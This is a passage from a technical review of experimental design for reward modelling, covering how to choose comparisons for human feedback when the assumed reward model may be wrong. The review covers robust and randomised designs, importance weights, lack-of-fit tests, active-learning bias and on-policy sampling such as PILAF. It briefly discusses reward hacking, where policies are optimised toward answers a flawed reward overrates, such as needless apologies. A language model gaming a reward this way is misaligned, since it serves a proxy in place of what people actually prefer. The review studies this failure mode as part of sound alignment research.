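where X holds the primary and potential terms for every planned measurement and s is the prior standard deviation of a potential coefficient, in units of the noise. K is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each primary term and 1 for each potential term. The addition works like a few free observations of the potential terms, so the design spends less of the budget on them.

One suspected bend shows the effect. Let w be the combined share of the ratings at the two ends, with the rest in the middle. The determinant is then proportional to

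w²(1 − w) + kw, where k = 1/(ns²)

If k is below 1, the best share for the middle is (2 − √(1 + 3k))/3. If k is 1 or more, the middle gets nothing and the design remains two-ended. For s = 0.1, that gives:

| Ratings | Share in the middle |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 33% |

With 100 ratings, a bend of the expected size is too small to be worth measuring. With 10,000, the design is almost the same as if the developer were certain to fit a quadratic. The prior therefore matters mainly for small budgets. For a large budget, it matters far less than the choice of which terms to include in the model.

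The middle ratings help even if the developer still fits a straight line. With a third of the ratings in the middle, q is 2/3, so the design removes 75% of the avoidable squared bias from a quadratic bend, the same as the half-and-half mixture. But the ratings still fall on only three answers, so a peculiarity of one of those answers can distort the fit. On a line of 40 answers, B is above 13, compared with 5.8 for the mixture.

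The same idea works for comparisons. With one short, one medium and one long answer, a planner who trusts the linear model compares only the short and long answers. That comparison can't detect a symmetric bend, because the bend affects both answers equally and cancels out. If the planner adds a potential squared term, a large budget is split equally among the three pairs.

This method is widely available. The documentation for the statistics program JMP warns that a D-optimal design might not let users check the model, and recommends the Bayesian version when terms outside the assumed model may have an effect. Ruggoo and Vandebroek describe a later criterion by Goos and colleagues that also penalises bias directly, by measuring how much of each omitted term would end up in the fitted primary weights.

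All these designs depend on the list of terms. A developer can add squares and products of measured features, but can't add sarcasm or a well-chosen example, because X has no column for them. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), by Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, needs no such list. It treats design as a game against an adversary who can change the assumed model only by a limited amount, measured in terms of information.

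### Why choose at random?

If the pool is small enough to label completely, spreading the labels evenly over it causes no avoidable bias. Most pools of comparisons are far too large for that, and if the selection is fixed, an adversary can put the errors on exactly the selected items. Selecting items at random prevents this, as long as the errors don't depend on which items are drawn.

*Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies with application to model-robust design* (Waite and Woods, 2020) gives a small example of the advantage of choosing a design at random. An experimenter can take three measurements at x = −1, 0 or 1 to fit a straight line. Someone else will later ask for a prediction at one of these points, but the experimenter doesn't know which. The best fixed design takes one measurement at each point, and its largest prediction variance is 0.83σ². If the experimenter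 instead measures once at each end and tosses a coin to decide which end gets the third measurement, the largest expected variance is 0.75σ². Either outcome of the toss would be a poor fixed design, because the variance is σ² at the end measured only once, but the person asking for the prediction can't know which end that will be.

The gain is much larger for model errors. On a continuous range, every fixed design has an infinite worst-case loss. Waite and Woods keep the expected loss finite by surrounding each planned point with a small box and shifting all the points by the same random amount. In an example with 12 measurements, three features and a quadratic model, the bound on the root-mean-square error was 34% higher than that of the variance-optimal design without model error. If the model is right, the random design is typically about 70% as efficient as the optimal one. A full search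 for the best random design took about 70 minutes, while a shortcut that starts from the variance-optimal design took seconds and was 97% as good.

Wiens's 2024 version draws each point from a cluster around the points of the optimal design. For a straight line, moderately wide clusters gave 10% more variance than very tight ones but reduced the maximum squared bias from 319 to 2.7. The sampling method also matters. In a simulation with ten points, drawing them independently from Huber's minimax density gave an average loss of 2.72, compared with 2.31 for the density itself. Dividing the range into intervals and drawing one point from each gave a loss closer to 2.31.

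A random design is fixed once it has been drawn, and the draw may be unlucky. Waite and Woods answer that the truth doesn't change in response to the draw, so a bad match between the two is unlikely. This seems right for people's preferences, which exist before the developer selects any comparisons. It is less convincing when the reward model is used for reinforcement learning, because training moves the language model towards answers that the fitted reward overrates, and those answers depend on the draw. Random designs limit the expected error over a fixed target distribution, but not over answers that an optimiser finds afterwards.

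Random selection protects against model error only if it covers the whole region where the developer will use the reward. Dope also draws its comparisons at random, but its D-optimal shares can leave most of the pool with no chance of selection. *Refined bounds for randomized experimental design* (Rizk, Colin and colleagues, 2020) proves that random draws from a G-optimal design come close to its ideal precision as the sample grows, but that result concerns variance under a correct linear model.

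### Importance weights

When candidates are drawn unevenly, ordinary least squares converges on the line that best fits the answers drawn rather than the target distribution. Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that this is why Box and Draper found bias so important. The remedy is to multiply each squared error by an importance weight, which is the candidate's share of the target divided by its chance of selection. The weighted fit converges on the best line for the target, regardless of how candidates are drawn or what the true response is.

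The price is variance. Azriel's approximation for many labels, written for a finite pool, is

n × (average squared distance from the best fit) ≈ Σ λᵢ²hᵢ(σ² + ψᵢ²)/πᵢ

Here λᵢ is candidate i's share of the target, πᵢ is its chance of selection, and ψᵢ is its model error. The leverage hᵢ is the scaled prediction variance at candidate i when the labels follow the target distribution. Its average is d, the number of weights.

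The half-and-half mixture is a poor choice for a developer who plans to use importance weights. Its end answers get a weight of 0.095 and the others get 2, so half of the ratings have almost no effect on the weighted fit. By this formula, the noise term is 3.6σ²/n, compared with 1.5σ²/n without weights and 2σ²/n for the even spread. The smallest noise term that any πᵢ can give on this line is about 1.9σ²/n, only 5% below the even spread. Importance weights thus remove the avoidable bias, but they also remove almost all of the two-ended design's variance advantage.

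In a Bradley-Terry fit, the developer would multiply each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by its weight. In the earlier example with three answers, judges preferred A to C only 60% of the time, and the optimal design included no A-C comparisons. Weights can't help that design because there are no A-C labels to weight. If the developer reserves 5% of the labels for A-C and splits the rest equally between the other two pairs, A-C labels get a weight of 6.7 and the others 0.7. The fit then converges to the one for an even spread, which predicts that A beats C 82% of the time instead of 98.8%, still well above the true 60%. By a standard rule of thumb for weighted data, 10,000 such labels give about as much precision as 3,700 evenly spread ones.

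### Sampling by leverage

In leverage-score sampling, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its leverage times its share of the target. For a straight line on the interval, the leverage is 1 + 3x², so answers at the ends are selected four times as often as those in the middle, and each of their labels gets a quarter of the weight. This sampling density is almost exactly Huber's minimax density for ν = 0.5, which is proportional to x² + 0.325.

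With these chances, hᵢ cancels in Azriel's formula, and the right-hand side becomes

d × (σ² + average squared model error)

The result holds for any pattern of model errors, however concentrated. With 36 features, σ = 1, a root-mean-square model error of 0.2 and 10,000 ratings, the fit's average squared error is about 0.004 higher than the best linear reward's. The best linear reward has an average squared error of 0.04, which no design can remove.

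Uniform random draws have the same noise term, dσ², but model errors at high-leverage candidates count for more. On the 40-answer line, model errors whose squares sum to 1 can add 19 to the total squared error over the pool with the fixed two-ended design. In expectation, they add at most about 0.04 with 100 uniform random draws and at most about 0.02 with 100 leverage draws.

Azriel also tested small samples by fitting a straight line to 50 ratings generated from a quadratic, with a mean squared model error as large as the noise variance. Leverage sampling had 14% less error than uniform random sampling in this test, and 27% less when he fitted a quadratic to a cubic. Azriel proves that leverage sampling is exactly minimax for a straight line if the noise variance is no larger than the limit on the mean squared model error. If the noise is larger, the best sampling probabilities grow with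 the square root of the leverage over part of the range, or over all of it as the noise becomes very large. That case is more relevant for comparisons, where the noise variance is about 4 on the log-odds scale near even odds. The two rules performed almost equally well in his tests with more noise, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

Leverage sampling is most useful for lopsided pools. In the earlier pool of 100 comparisons, only one varied in accuracy, and 100 uniform random draws would miss it 37% of the time. Leverage sampling gives that comparison half of the draws, as the D-optimal design does.

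The main weakness of leverage sampling, which that example also shows, is that it converges on the best linear fit to the whole pool, and even that fit can represent a preference for tone as a preference for accuracy. Only a pool with more comparisons between responses that differ in accuracy would help.

A related method, volume sampling, draws whole sets of candidates with probability proportional to the determinant of their information matrix, so a set is unlikely to contain several near-duplicates. However, Camilleri, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2021) note in *High-Dimensional Experimental Design and Kernel Bandits* that such methods are limited to specific optimality criteria.

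### When there are more features than labels

Least squares is unstable unless there are many more random draws than features. Camilleri and colleagues replace it with an estimator that works for any number of features. Each draw gives a rough estimate of the reward at z, zᵀM⁻¹xy, where x holds the features of the drawn answer, y is its rating and M is the information matrix of the planned design. If the model is right, these estimates average to the true reward.

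A few of them can be enormous, so the method does not take a plain average. One alternative is the median of means: split the estimates into groups, average each group, and take the median of those averages. A single extreme value can then spoil only one group. If the model error is at most e everywhere and no reward is larger than R, the prediction error is, with high probability, at most about

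√v(z) × (e + √((R² + σ²)/n))

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor in the second term. The developer doesn't need to know e, and the noise can have heavy tails.

The robust average does not remove the model error, which can still grow to e√d with a G-optimal design, as it can with least squares. The estimator also has more noise, because it uses the planned frequencies instead of the actual ones. If a high-scoring answer comes up more often than planned, its whole reward distorts the estimate, so the bound contains R² + σ² instead of σ² alone. With R = 2 and σ = 1, this is 5 instead of 1, so the bound requires five times as many labels.

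Predictions can still be inaccurate even when a design can use fewer labels than features. With 3,072 features and 1,000 labels, the noise part of this bound is about 3.9 before the constants are included, which is larger than the rewards. Camilleri and colleagues add a regularisation term, which shrinks the estimates and lowers v(z) when most of the variation lies in a few directions. Language-model embeddings may well vary in this way, but the shrinkage adds a bias that depends on the size of the true weights.

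## Can a feedback budget reveal and correct a wrong model?

Robust designs limit the harm from an undetected model error. Labels can also expose the error and let the developer fit a better model, but only if they cover comparisons that the assumed model predicts badly. An optimal design may include no such comparisons. Active selection doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it uses the same wrong model to choose the next comparison.

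### A wrong reward that fits perfectly

Suppose an answer's true score is x − x², where x is its length, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Judges like extra length up to x = 0.5 and dislike it after that. The developer assumes a linear reward, θx, and guesses that θ is 1.

The most informative gap in x would be 2.4, but the widest available is 2, so the D-optimal design uses the whole budget to compare x = 1 with x = −1. The true scores of these answers are 0 and −2, and judges prefer the longer one 88% of the time. A slope of θ = 1 reproduces that rate exactly, so no number of labels on this pair will show that the model is wrong. The developer concludes that the longest answer is best, but an answer at x = 0.5 has a higher true score, 0.25.

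This table shows what other comparisons would reveal if the developer already knew the fitted slope precisely. The last column gives the number of labels needed for the difference between the predicted and true win rates to reach two standard errors.

| Comparison | Predicted win rate of the first answer | True win rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against −1 | 88% | 88% | No number is enough |
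| 0.5 against −0.5 | 73% | 73% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 against 1 | 38% | 56% | 29 |
| 0 against 1 | 27% | 50% | 19 |
| 0 against −1 | 73% | 88% | 19 |

When the error is two standard errors in size, a test at the 5% level has about a 50% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about twice as many labels. For the comparison of 0.5 with 1, that is nearly 60 labels, or less than 1% of a budget of 10,000.

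The second row shows that an extra comparison doesn't always help, because the squared term cancels there too.

Correcting the error takes more labels than detecting it. If the developer adds a term bx² to the reward and collects 30 labels comparing length 0.5 with length 1, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.5. The true value is −1, so the estimate could easily be close to zero. With 300 labels the standard error falls to about 0.16, and the developer can place the best length between roughly 0.4 and 0.7.

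### What a lack-of-fit test needs

A lack-of-fit test checks whether a model's errors are larger than noise can explain. With ratings, the scatter among repeated ratings of the same answer measures the noise. The distances between the average ratings and the fitted curve reflect both noise and model error. The test therefore needs repeated labels and more distinct points than the model has parameters. With too few points, the curve usually passes through every average and leaves nothing to test. With comparisons, p(1 − p) already gives the noise, but the test still needs repeated labels to measure each pair's own win rate.

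Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, point out that the classical D- and G-optimal designs for a polynomial with k coefficients have only k distinct points, so they cannot detect deviations from the polynomial. They propose reserving a share r of the measurements for testing and choosing the rest to estimate the model as precisely as possible.

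When the model is a straight line and departures from it matter equally wherever they occur, the best such design spreads the share r evenly and puts the rest at the two ends. With r = 1/2, this is the half-and-half mixture that also protects against bias. Its slope variance is 50% higher than the two-ended design's, and it needs twice as many ratings as an even spread to guarantee the same chance of detecting an error of a given size. With r = 0.2, the slope variance is only 15% higher than the two-ended design's, but the test needs five times as many ratings as with an even spread.

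If the test rejects the model, Bischoff and Miller consider the data useless for estimating the model's parameters. A developer could still use the evenly spread ratings to fit a more flexible reward.

When every answer has its own free score, there are no features to check, so the test must rely on inconsistencies between pairs. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, assume that judges report the size of each score gap. They fit one score per item and add up the squared differences between the observed and fitted gaps. If the compared pairs contain no closed loop, this sum is always zero and the test can't detect anything. The earlier design had this problem because it compared only A-B and B-C. Adding A-C fixes it by closing the loop.

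The older Kendall-Smith test counts triangles in which the majority preferences form a cycle. It would miss the earlier example with win rates of 90%, 90% and 60%, because A still beats C. Singh and Davidov's test uses the sizes of the gaps, so it can detect such inconsistencies. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons of every pair, their test detected two inconsistent triangles 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the Kendall-Smith test. On basketball results, it rejected the assumption of consistent scores in all nine seasons they examined.

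Uneven budgets make detection harder. In another simulation, most pairs had only a few comparisons, and the single inconsistent triangle was among the well-sampled pairs. The test detected the triangle 11% of the time when run on every pair and 68% when run only on pairs with at least ten comparisons. Singh and Davidov also show that in a large set of items, a small number of inconsistent triangles is undetectable unless the researcher already suspects which items are involved. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a dataset fits the Bradley-Terry model itself.

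Many preference datasets, including the Anthropic pool, have only one pair of answers per prompt, so they can't support a test based on loops. A developer who wants this check has to collect at least three answers to some prompts and label all three pairs.

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular error can estimate the average squared error with the earlier method of collecting two independent labels on each of many random pairs. If the predictions are off by 10 percentage points on a typical pair, the estimate will be about two standard errors above zero after 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 labels. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer labels, about 100 to find an error of the same size on one pair.

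### Placing labels where rival models disagree

Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a way to design such a specific test in 1975. In a T-optimal design, the planner treats one model as true and chooses the measurements that a rival model would fit worst. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, define the quantity to maximise as

Δ = minimum over the rival's parameters of Σ wᵢ(η(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ))²

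Here η is the model assumed to be true, η₂ is the rival and wᵢ is the share of the measurements at xᵢ. The minimum matters because the rival's parameters are set to their best-fitting values after the design is fixed. A T-optimal design has been shown to maximise the power of the likelihood ratio test against small deviations.

They also prove that when the rival is fitted to make its largest error as small as possible, the design uses only points where that largest error occurs. For ratings of x − x², the best straight line by this standard is x − 0.5. Its largest error, 0.5, occurs at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the design puts half the ratings in the middle and a quarter at each end. Δ is then 0.25, compared with 0.089 for the even spread, which would need 2.8 times as many ratings for the same power.

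When judges report score gaps, the same calculation assigns half the labels to comparing 0 with 1 and half to comparing 0 with −1. This design also works well with ordinary win-or-lose labels. The answers in each comparison differ by one unit of length, so a linear reward must predict the same win rate for the longer answer in both. The best-fitting prediction is 69%, but the true rates are 50% and 88%. With about 20 labels in total, the difference between the true rates is two standard errors, and the developer doesn't need an earlier estimate of the slope.

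The design depends on which rival model the planner considers. When the larger model has more than one extra term, the design also depends on guesses about the sizes of those terms, and *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) warns that it may be very sensitive to a wrong guess. The Bayesian version averages over several guesses instead of relying on one. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) also considers the worst case over a range of guesses.

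A T-optimal design may show that the simpler model is wrong without providing enough information to fit the larger one. Dette and Titoff find that such a design usually has too few distinct points to estimate all the larger model's parameters. In their example of testing a line against a cubic, a T-optimal design can have only three points, but estimating a cubic's four coefficients requires at least four. Other T-optimal designs for the same problem have four points, so a planner can use one of those without losing power.

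### When the model also chooses the questions

Active selection uses the model both to choose each comparison and to interpret the answer. In the length example, as in the earlier one with three answers, new labels keep confirming the fitted model, so the selection rule never selects another pair.

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm this bias does. A Bayesian adaptive design starts with a prior over the parameters, selects the question with the largest expected information gain, updates the prior with the answer, and repeats. They compared this method with drawing questions at random from the target distribution.

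One study ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, fitting polynomials to data from a quadratic. With a quadratic or cubic model, adaptive selection learned faster than random selection, and both converged on the best possible fit. With a straight-line model, adaptive selection led to worse predictions than random selection. This excess error, called active learning bias, was larger when the true curve was further from a line.

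For linear regression, the measured values don't affect which question comes next, so the adaptive design approaches the ordinary D-optimal design. The extra harm when the true function was more curved therefore came entirely from fitting the wrong model to the data. With comparisons, the labels affect p, so an error can also affect which comparisons are chosen later.

Sloman and colleagues also simulated people who chose whether to accept a gamble. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, adaptive selection converged faster than random selection and caused no bias. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, adaptive selection led to consistently worse predictions over 100 questions.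 This test resembles a feedback budget more closely than the polynomial test does, because the labels were choices and the error was in the assumed form of people's preferences.

Assuming more noise than there was reduced the bias. In the polynomial experiments, assuming a noise standard deviation ten times too large eliminated it. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues kept the original questions and changed only the noise in the fitted model. The improvement was almost the same, so it came from less confident predictions rather than better questions. This helps a developer who needs well-calibrated probabilities but does little for one who wants the highest-scoring answer, because assuming more noise moves the fitted line only through the influence of the prior.

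### Choosing data that offset the model's error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the prediction error into three parts. Let B be the error of the best function the model can give, and let E be the difference between the fitted function and that best one. The average squared error over the target distribution is then

average of B² + average of E² + 2 × average of BE

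More data can't reduce the first part. The last part depends on whether the two errors tend to have the same sign. If the best function is 0.3 too high for some answer, a fitted function that is 0.1 higher still has a squared error of 0.16, while one that is 0.1 lower than the best function has a squared error of 0.04. Tang and colleagues call the first case error amplification and the second de-amplification.

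Their selection rule, R-IDeA, multiplies three quantities for each candidate question:

- Informativeness is the expected information gain.
- Representativeness is higher if adding the question would make the selected data more like a sample from the target distribution.
- De-amplification is higher if the current fit disagrees strongly with a second model, which the method trains to fit the same data while making different predictions.

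The second model stands in for the unknown best possible function. The rule is meant to collect data where the fit can still change a lot, and so stop adding to the model's own error. But it measures only the size of the disagreement, while amplification depends on the signs of the errors, so the rule is only indirectly connected to amplification.

Tang and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations: fitting a line to a quadratic, locating signal sources from intensity measurements, and choosing when to take blood samples after a patient received a drug. R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three when the model was wrong. In the last two, the data it selected were also the least representative of the target distribution. Tang and colleagues conclude that prediction error doesn't depend only on the mismatch between the selected data and the target. This qualifies the earlier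 bounds based on the density ratio, which describe the worst case.

R-IDeA's advantage in the first experiment must have come from a smaller E, not from de-amplification. Tang and colleagues note that the BE term vanishes in linear regression, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with any other line. De-amplification therefore can't reduce the average error over the target distribution when a linear reward is fitted to ratings, though it could matter for predicted win probabilities or for a neural network.

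The rule also needs a sample from the target distribution. A developer can sample from the existing candidate pool, but not from the answers a language model will produce after further training. None of the three experiments used human preferences, and the rule has settings that Tang and colleagues don't yet know how to choose automatically.

### Giving each label less influence

Another approach is to limit how much any label can change the model. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the usual Bayesian update with

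new belief ∝ old belief × exp(−ω × loss)

The loss measures how badly a parameter value fits the new label, and ω is a learning rate. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ω = 1 gives the ordinary update and ω = 0.5 makes each label count as half a label. Other losses give less weight to surprising outcomes. The method uses the same rule to select questions, so possible outcomes that it would discount also have less influence on the choice of the next question.

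One of their four tests was a preference task in which a simulated agent answered ten questions about pairs of baskets of goods. With ω = 0.6, the method had low error when the model was right, when the data contained outliers and when the assumed noise was wrong. In a drug-dosing test with five measurements, the method did worse than the ordinary one when the model was right, but versions that discount outliers often did best when the model was wrong. R-IDeA did much worse than the other methods when the model was wrong in that test, although it had done best in Tang and colleagues' own drug experiment. The two studies used different kinds of model error, so neither result shows that one method is better in general.

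Maximin Bayesian design reaches a similar update from a worst-case argument. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the best response to their adversary is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, and to choose designs by a measure of information that penalises unreliable gains. In a linear regression with unexpectedly heavy-tailed noise, the error of the estimated parameters fell from 0.257 with the ordinary method to 0.247 with α = 0.056. It fell further, from 0.106 to 0.071 with α = 0.147, in a simulated trial that divided 100 people between two versions of a product.

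However, a design can be robust in this sense and still collect no data on one of the two versions. The robust design in that trial assigned all 100 people to one version, while the ordinary design split them 41 to 59. Assigning everyone to one version worked because the simulation drew the true success rates from the assumed prior, which made up for the missing data. At the same α, Barlas and colleagues' method split the people 39 to 61, with an error of 0.076.

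Neither method solves the length example. Raising every likelihood to the same power flattens the belief about θ but leaves its peak at 1. In Barlas and colleagues' linear regression test, most methods still chose measurements at the extremes. These approaches mainly protect against unreliable labels and overconfidence, and don't make a developer look for a bend in the middle.

### Correcting the sample after selection

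A developer can also let the model choose the data and correct for the choice when fitting. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, extend importance weights to active selection, where the chance of choosing an item changes at every step and labelled items leave the pool. If the pool has N items and the developer labels M of them, the mth item gets the weight

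1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q was its chance of selection at that step. Suppose a developer labels 100 of 1,000 items. If the first choice was ten times as likely as under random selection, its weight is 0.19. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.9. Random selection gives every item a weight of 1.

With these weights, the average loss of any fixed model on the selected items is an unbiased estimate of its average loss on the whole population. This holds only if every unlabelled item has some chance of selection at each step, so a rule that always takes the top-ranked item doesn't qualify. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, which meets the condition.

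The correction worked well for linear regression on nonlinear data. Even with few labels, the weighted fit was nearly as good as a line fitted to the whole pool. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the weights made predictions slightly worse, even though they removed the bias in the estimated loss without increasing its variance.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible model overfits, so its loss is lower on the training data than on new data. Active selection favours unusual and difficult items, which makes the training loss too high. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one leaves the other at full size. Overfitting was small for linear regression but about as large as the selection bias for the digits, and larger on a second set of images.

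The correction is therefore likely to help a developer who fits a few dozen weights to many thousands of labels, but it may not help one who retrains a whole network on a small batch. The PRISM experiment is probably closer to the second case, even though its reward was linear, because it had fewer than two labels per weight.

Like other importance weights, these recover at most the best reward of the assumed form. In the length example, a linear Bradley-Terry fit to evenly drawn pairs has a slope of about 0.95, so it still ranks the longest answer first. The developer has to add the squared term to correct the ranking.

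The weights are more widely useful for checking a reward model than for training it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them for evaluation, where overfitting is not a concern if the developer keeps the test labels out of training. The developer can concentrate the test labels on comparisons where the reward model seems most likely to fail and still estimate its average error over the whole pool.

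## Which robust strategies could transfer to alignment?

Most classical robust designs assume a fixed list of candidates, known features and a single target distribution. A developer who trains a language model on human comparisons usually has none of these. The language model generates the candidate answers, the features come from a network that the developer keeps retraining, and training shifts the target towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Classical designs also aim to limit prediction error, whereas the developer wants a good policy, and a reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a bad one.

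### Features that change with every fit

A minimax design guards against errors that a linear function of the features can't express. If retraining changes the features, those errors change too, and a pair that looked informative before may no longer be. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a language model's internal representation of the same prompt and answer differed significantly between training steps.

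Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their embeddings stay fixed, but their design still treats the current last layer as final. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are.

Random selection with known probabilities works better when the features change. The features then affect only each pair's chance of being chosen, and importance weights correct for that in the fit. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) tests a similar idea on medical data, using a deliberately wrong linear model to help decide which records to label. The wrong model made the estimates less precise, but they remained valid.

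### A pool with no natural limit

If judges may also compare answers to different prompts, 500 prompts with ten answers each give about 25 million possible comparisons. Shen and colleagues' random subset of 20,000 is less than 0.1% of them. Suppose the reward model is wrong about a kind of comparison that makes up one in 10,000 of the full pool. The subset would contain two of these on average, but 14% of the time it would contain none, and no design that chooses from the subset could then select one.

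Allowing comparisons across prompts made labels more efficient for every selection rule tested, so changing the pool of comparisons can help as well as changing the rule. A developer with only one pair of responses that differ in accuracy can also have the language model write more such pairs, instead of buying thousands of labels for the same one.

How a developer builds the pool also affects which reward the model learns. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs built by sampling N answers and picking the best. It finds a trade-off between margin (the score gap within pairs) and connectivity (how well the pairs link different answers). It recommends generating answers so that more labels fall on comparisons that matter for the target distribution.

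### How reward errors grow during training

RLHF penalizes moving away from the original model, with strength β. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so a small reward error can greatly change an answer's probability.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a needless apology, that all other answers have equal scores, and that β is 0.1:

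| Apologies overrated by | Share of answers with an apology after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 96% |

In the third row, the root-mean-square reward error is 0.016 on the original model's answers and 0.18 on the trained model's. A random check before training would almost certainly miss a problem that is obvious afterwards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how this depends on the number of labels. They recount an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then fell. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

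σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 in 1,000, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises the limit set by the labels by about a third. If p is 1, the increase is only 11%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and much smaller reward models were trained on the labels. For the smallest of these, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, but √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.803. The theory assumes that different answers have independent rewards and that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about those rewards, so it doesn't cover active selection.

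Gao and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback collected during training slows this decline, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Comparing the current model's own answers

The simplest way to keep feedback relevant as the language model changes is to keep collecting comparisons between its current answers, which researchers call on-policy sampling. In the answer-length example, suppose the language model now writes only answers with lengths from 0 to 1. Random pairs from that range give a fitted slope of 0, so the preference model scores all lengths equally. Picking a length at random from the range then has an expected loss of 0.08 instead of 0.25.

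*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why on-policy sampling can save labels. Let C measure how poorly the original model's answers cover the features that vary under the ideal policy. In the worst case, a fixed pool of those answers needs about C/ε² labels to get within ε of the ideal weights. On-policy sampling needs roughly the larger of C and R²/ε², where R limits the size of the weights. With C = 400, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, the fixed pool needs 40,000 labels and on-policy sampling needs 900, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes the preference model is right.

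In the same paper's chat experiment, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 32% to 41% with a fixed pool and to 45% with on-policy sampling. However, on-policy sampling also required new labels in every round. In the paper's summarisation test, it used five rounds of new labels, while the fixed-pool method trained five times on the first round's labels. These results don't separate the benefit of newer answers from that of more labels.

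Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the benefit depends on the language model. An AI judge labelled both kinds of pair. These are the changes in AlpacaEval win rate after one round, in percentage points:

| Language model | Fixed pool | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

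After a first round on the fixed pool, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers but only 3.0 from more of the fixed pool. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. This seems plausible, since comparing two bad answers reveals little about what a good one looks like.

*CroCo* (2026) found that training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on another model's answers raised scores by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Training it on its own answers worked better. Overall, the evidence favours training on the current model's answers once that model is reasonably good, and on a more varied pool before then.

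### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, go a step further and change how the current model generates the answers to compare. They describe the method for DPO, where the policy itself defines the reward: an answer scores β times the log of how much more likely the current model is to write it than the original model was. For each prompt, PILAF works like this:

1. With probability one half, sample both answers from the current model.
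2. Otherwise, sample one answer from a model pushed further in the direction that training has already taken, and the other from a model pulled back towards the original.
3. Ask the judge which answer is better, update the current model with DPO, and repeat.

The pushed and pulled versions mix the current and original models' scores for each possible next token. With β = 0.1, the pushed version uses 1.1 times the current model's scores minus 0.1 times the original's, and the pulled version uses 0.9 times the current model's scores plus 0.1 times the original's. If the original model gives two words equal probability and the current model gives the first 88%, the pushed version gives it 90% and the pulled version 86%. These differences are small for one word but add up over a long answer.

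The theoretical version of PILAF adjusts the coin's probability for each prompt. Its formula implies that, compared with sampling both answers from the current model, it multiplies the chance of drawing a pair by a factor proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the pair's predicted win rate. That factor is 2.8 times as large for a pair with a predicted win rate of 90% as for an even one. Roy and colleagues' rule does the opposite and collects labels in proportion to p(1 − p). A Bradley-Terry fit gives errors on lopsided pairs less influence, by about the same factor p(1 − p), so PILAF's sampling cancels that effect.

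Feng and colleagues prove that, as a result, each training step moves the policy in nearly the direction that most increases true reward minus the KL penalty. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, but not that the fitted reward has the right form. It leaves a second-order error, which is small only if the fitted score gaps are already close to the true ones.

Their statistical theorems assume a reward of the right form and show that the final policy's shortfall is then of order d/n, where d is the number of trainable parameters and n is the number of labels. A language model can have billions of trainable parameters, so the result doesn't give a useful figure for a real budget. The practical version also replaces the adjusted probability with a probability of one half and works one token at a time, so the theorems describe it only approximately.

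They tested PILAF with Llama 3.1 8B on the Anthropic prompts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork labelled the pairs and scored the results. The table covers the second round of training, and the last column is the reward minus 0.1 times the divergence:

| Pairs to compare | Reward | KL divergence | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
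| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One current, one original | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
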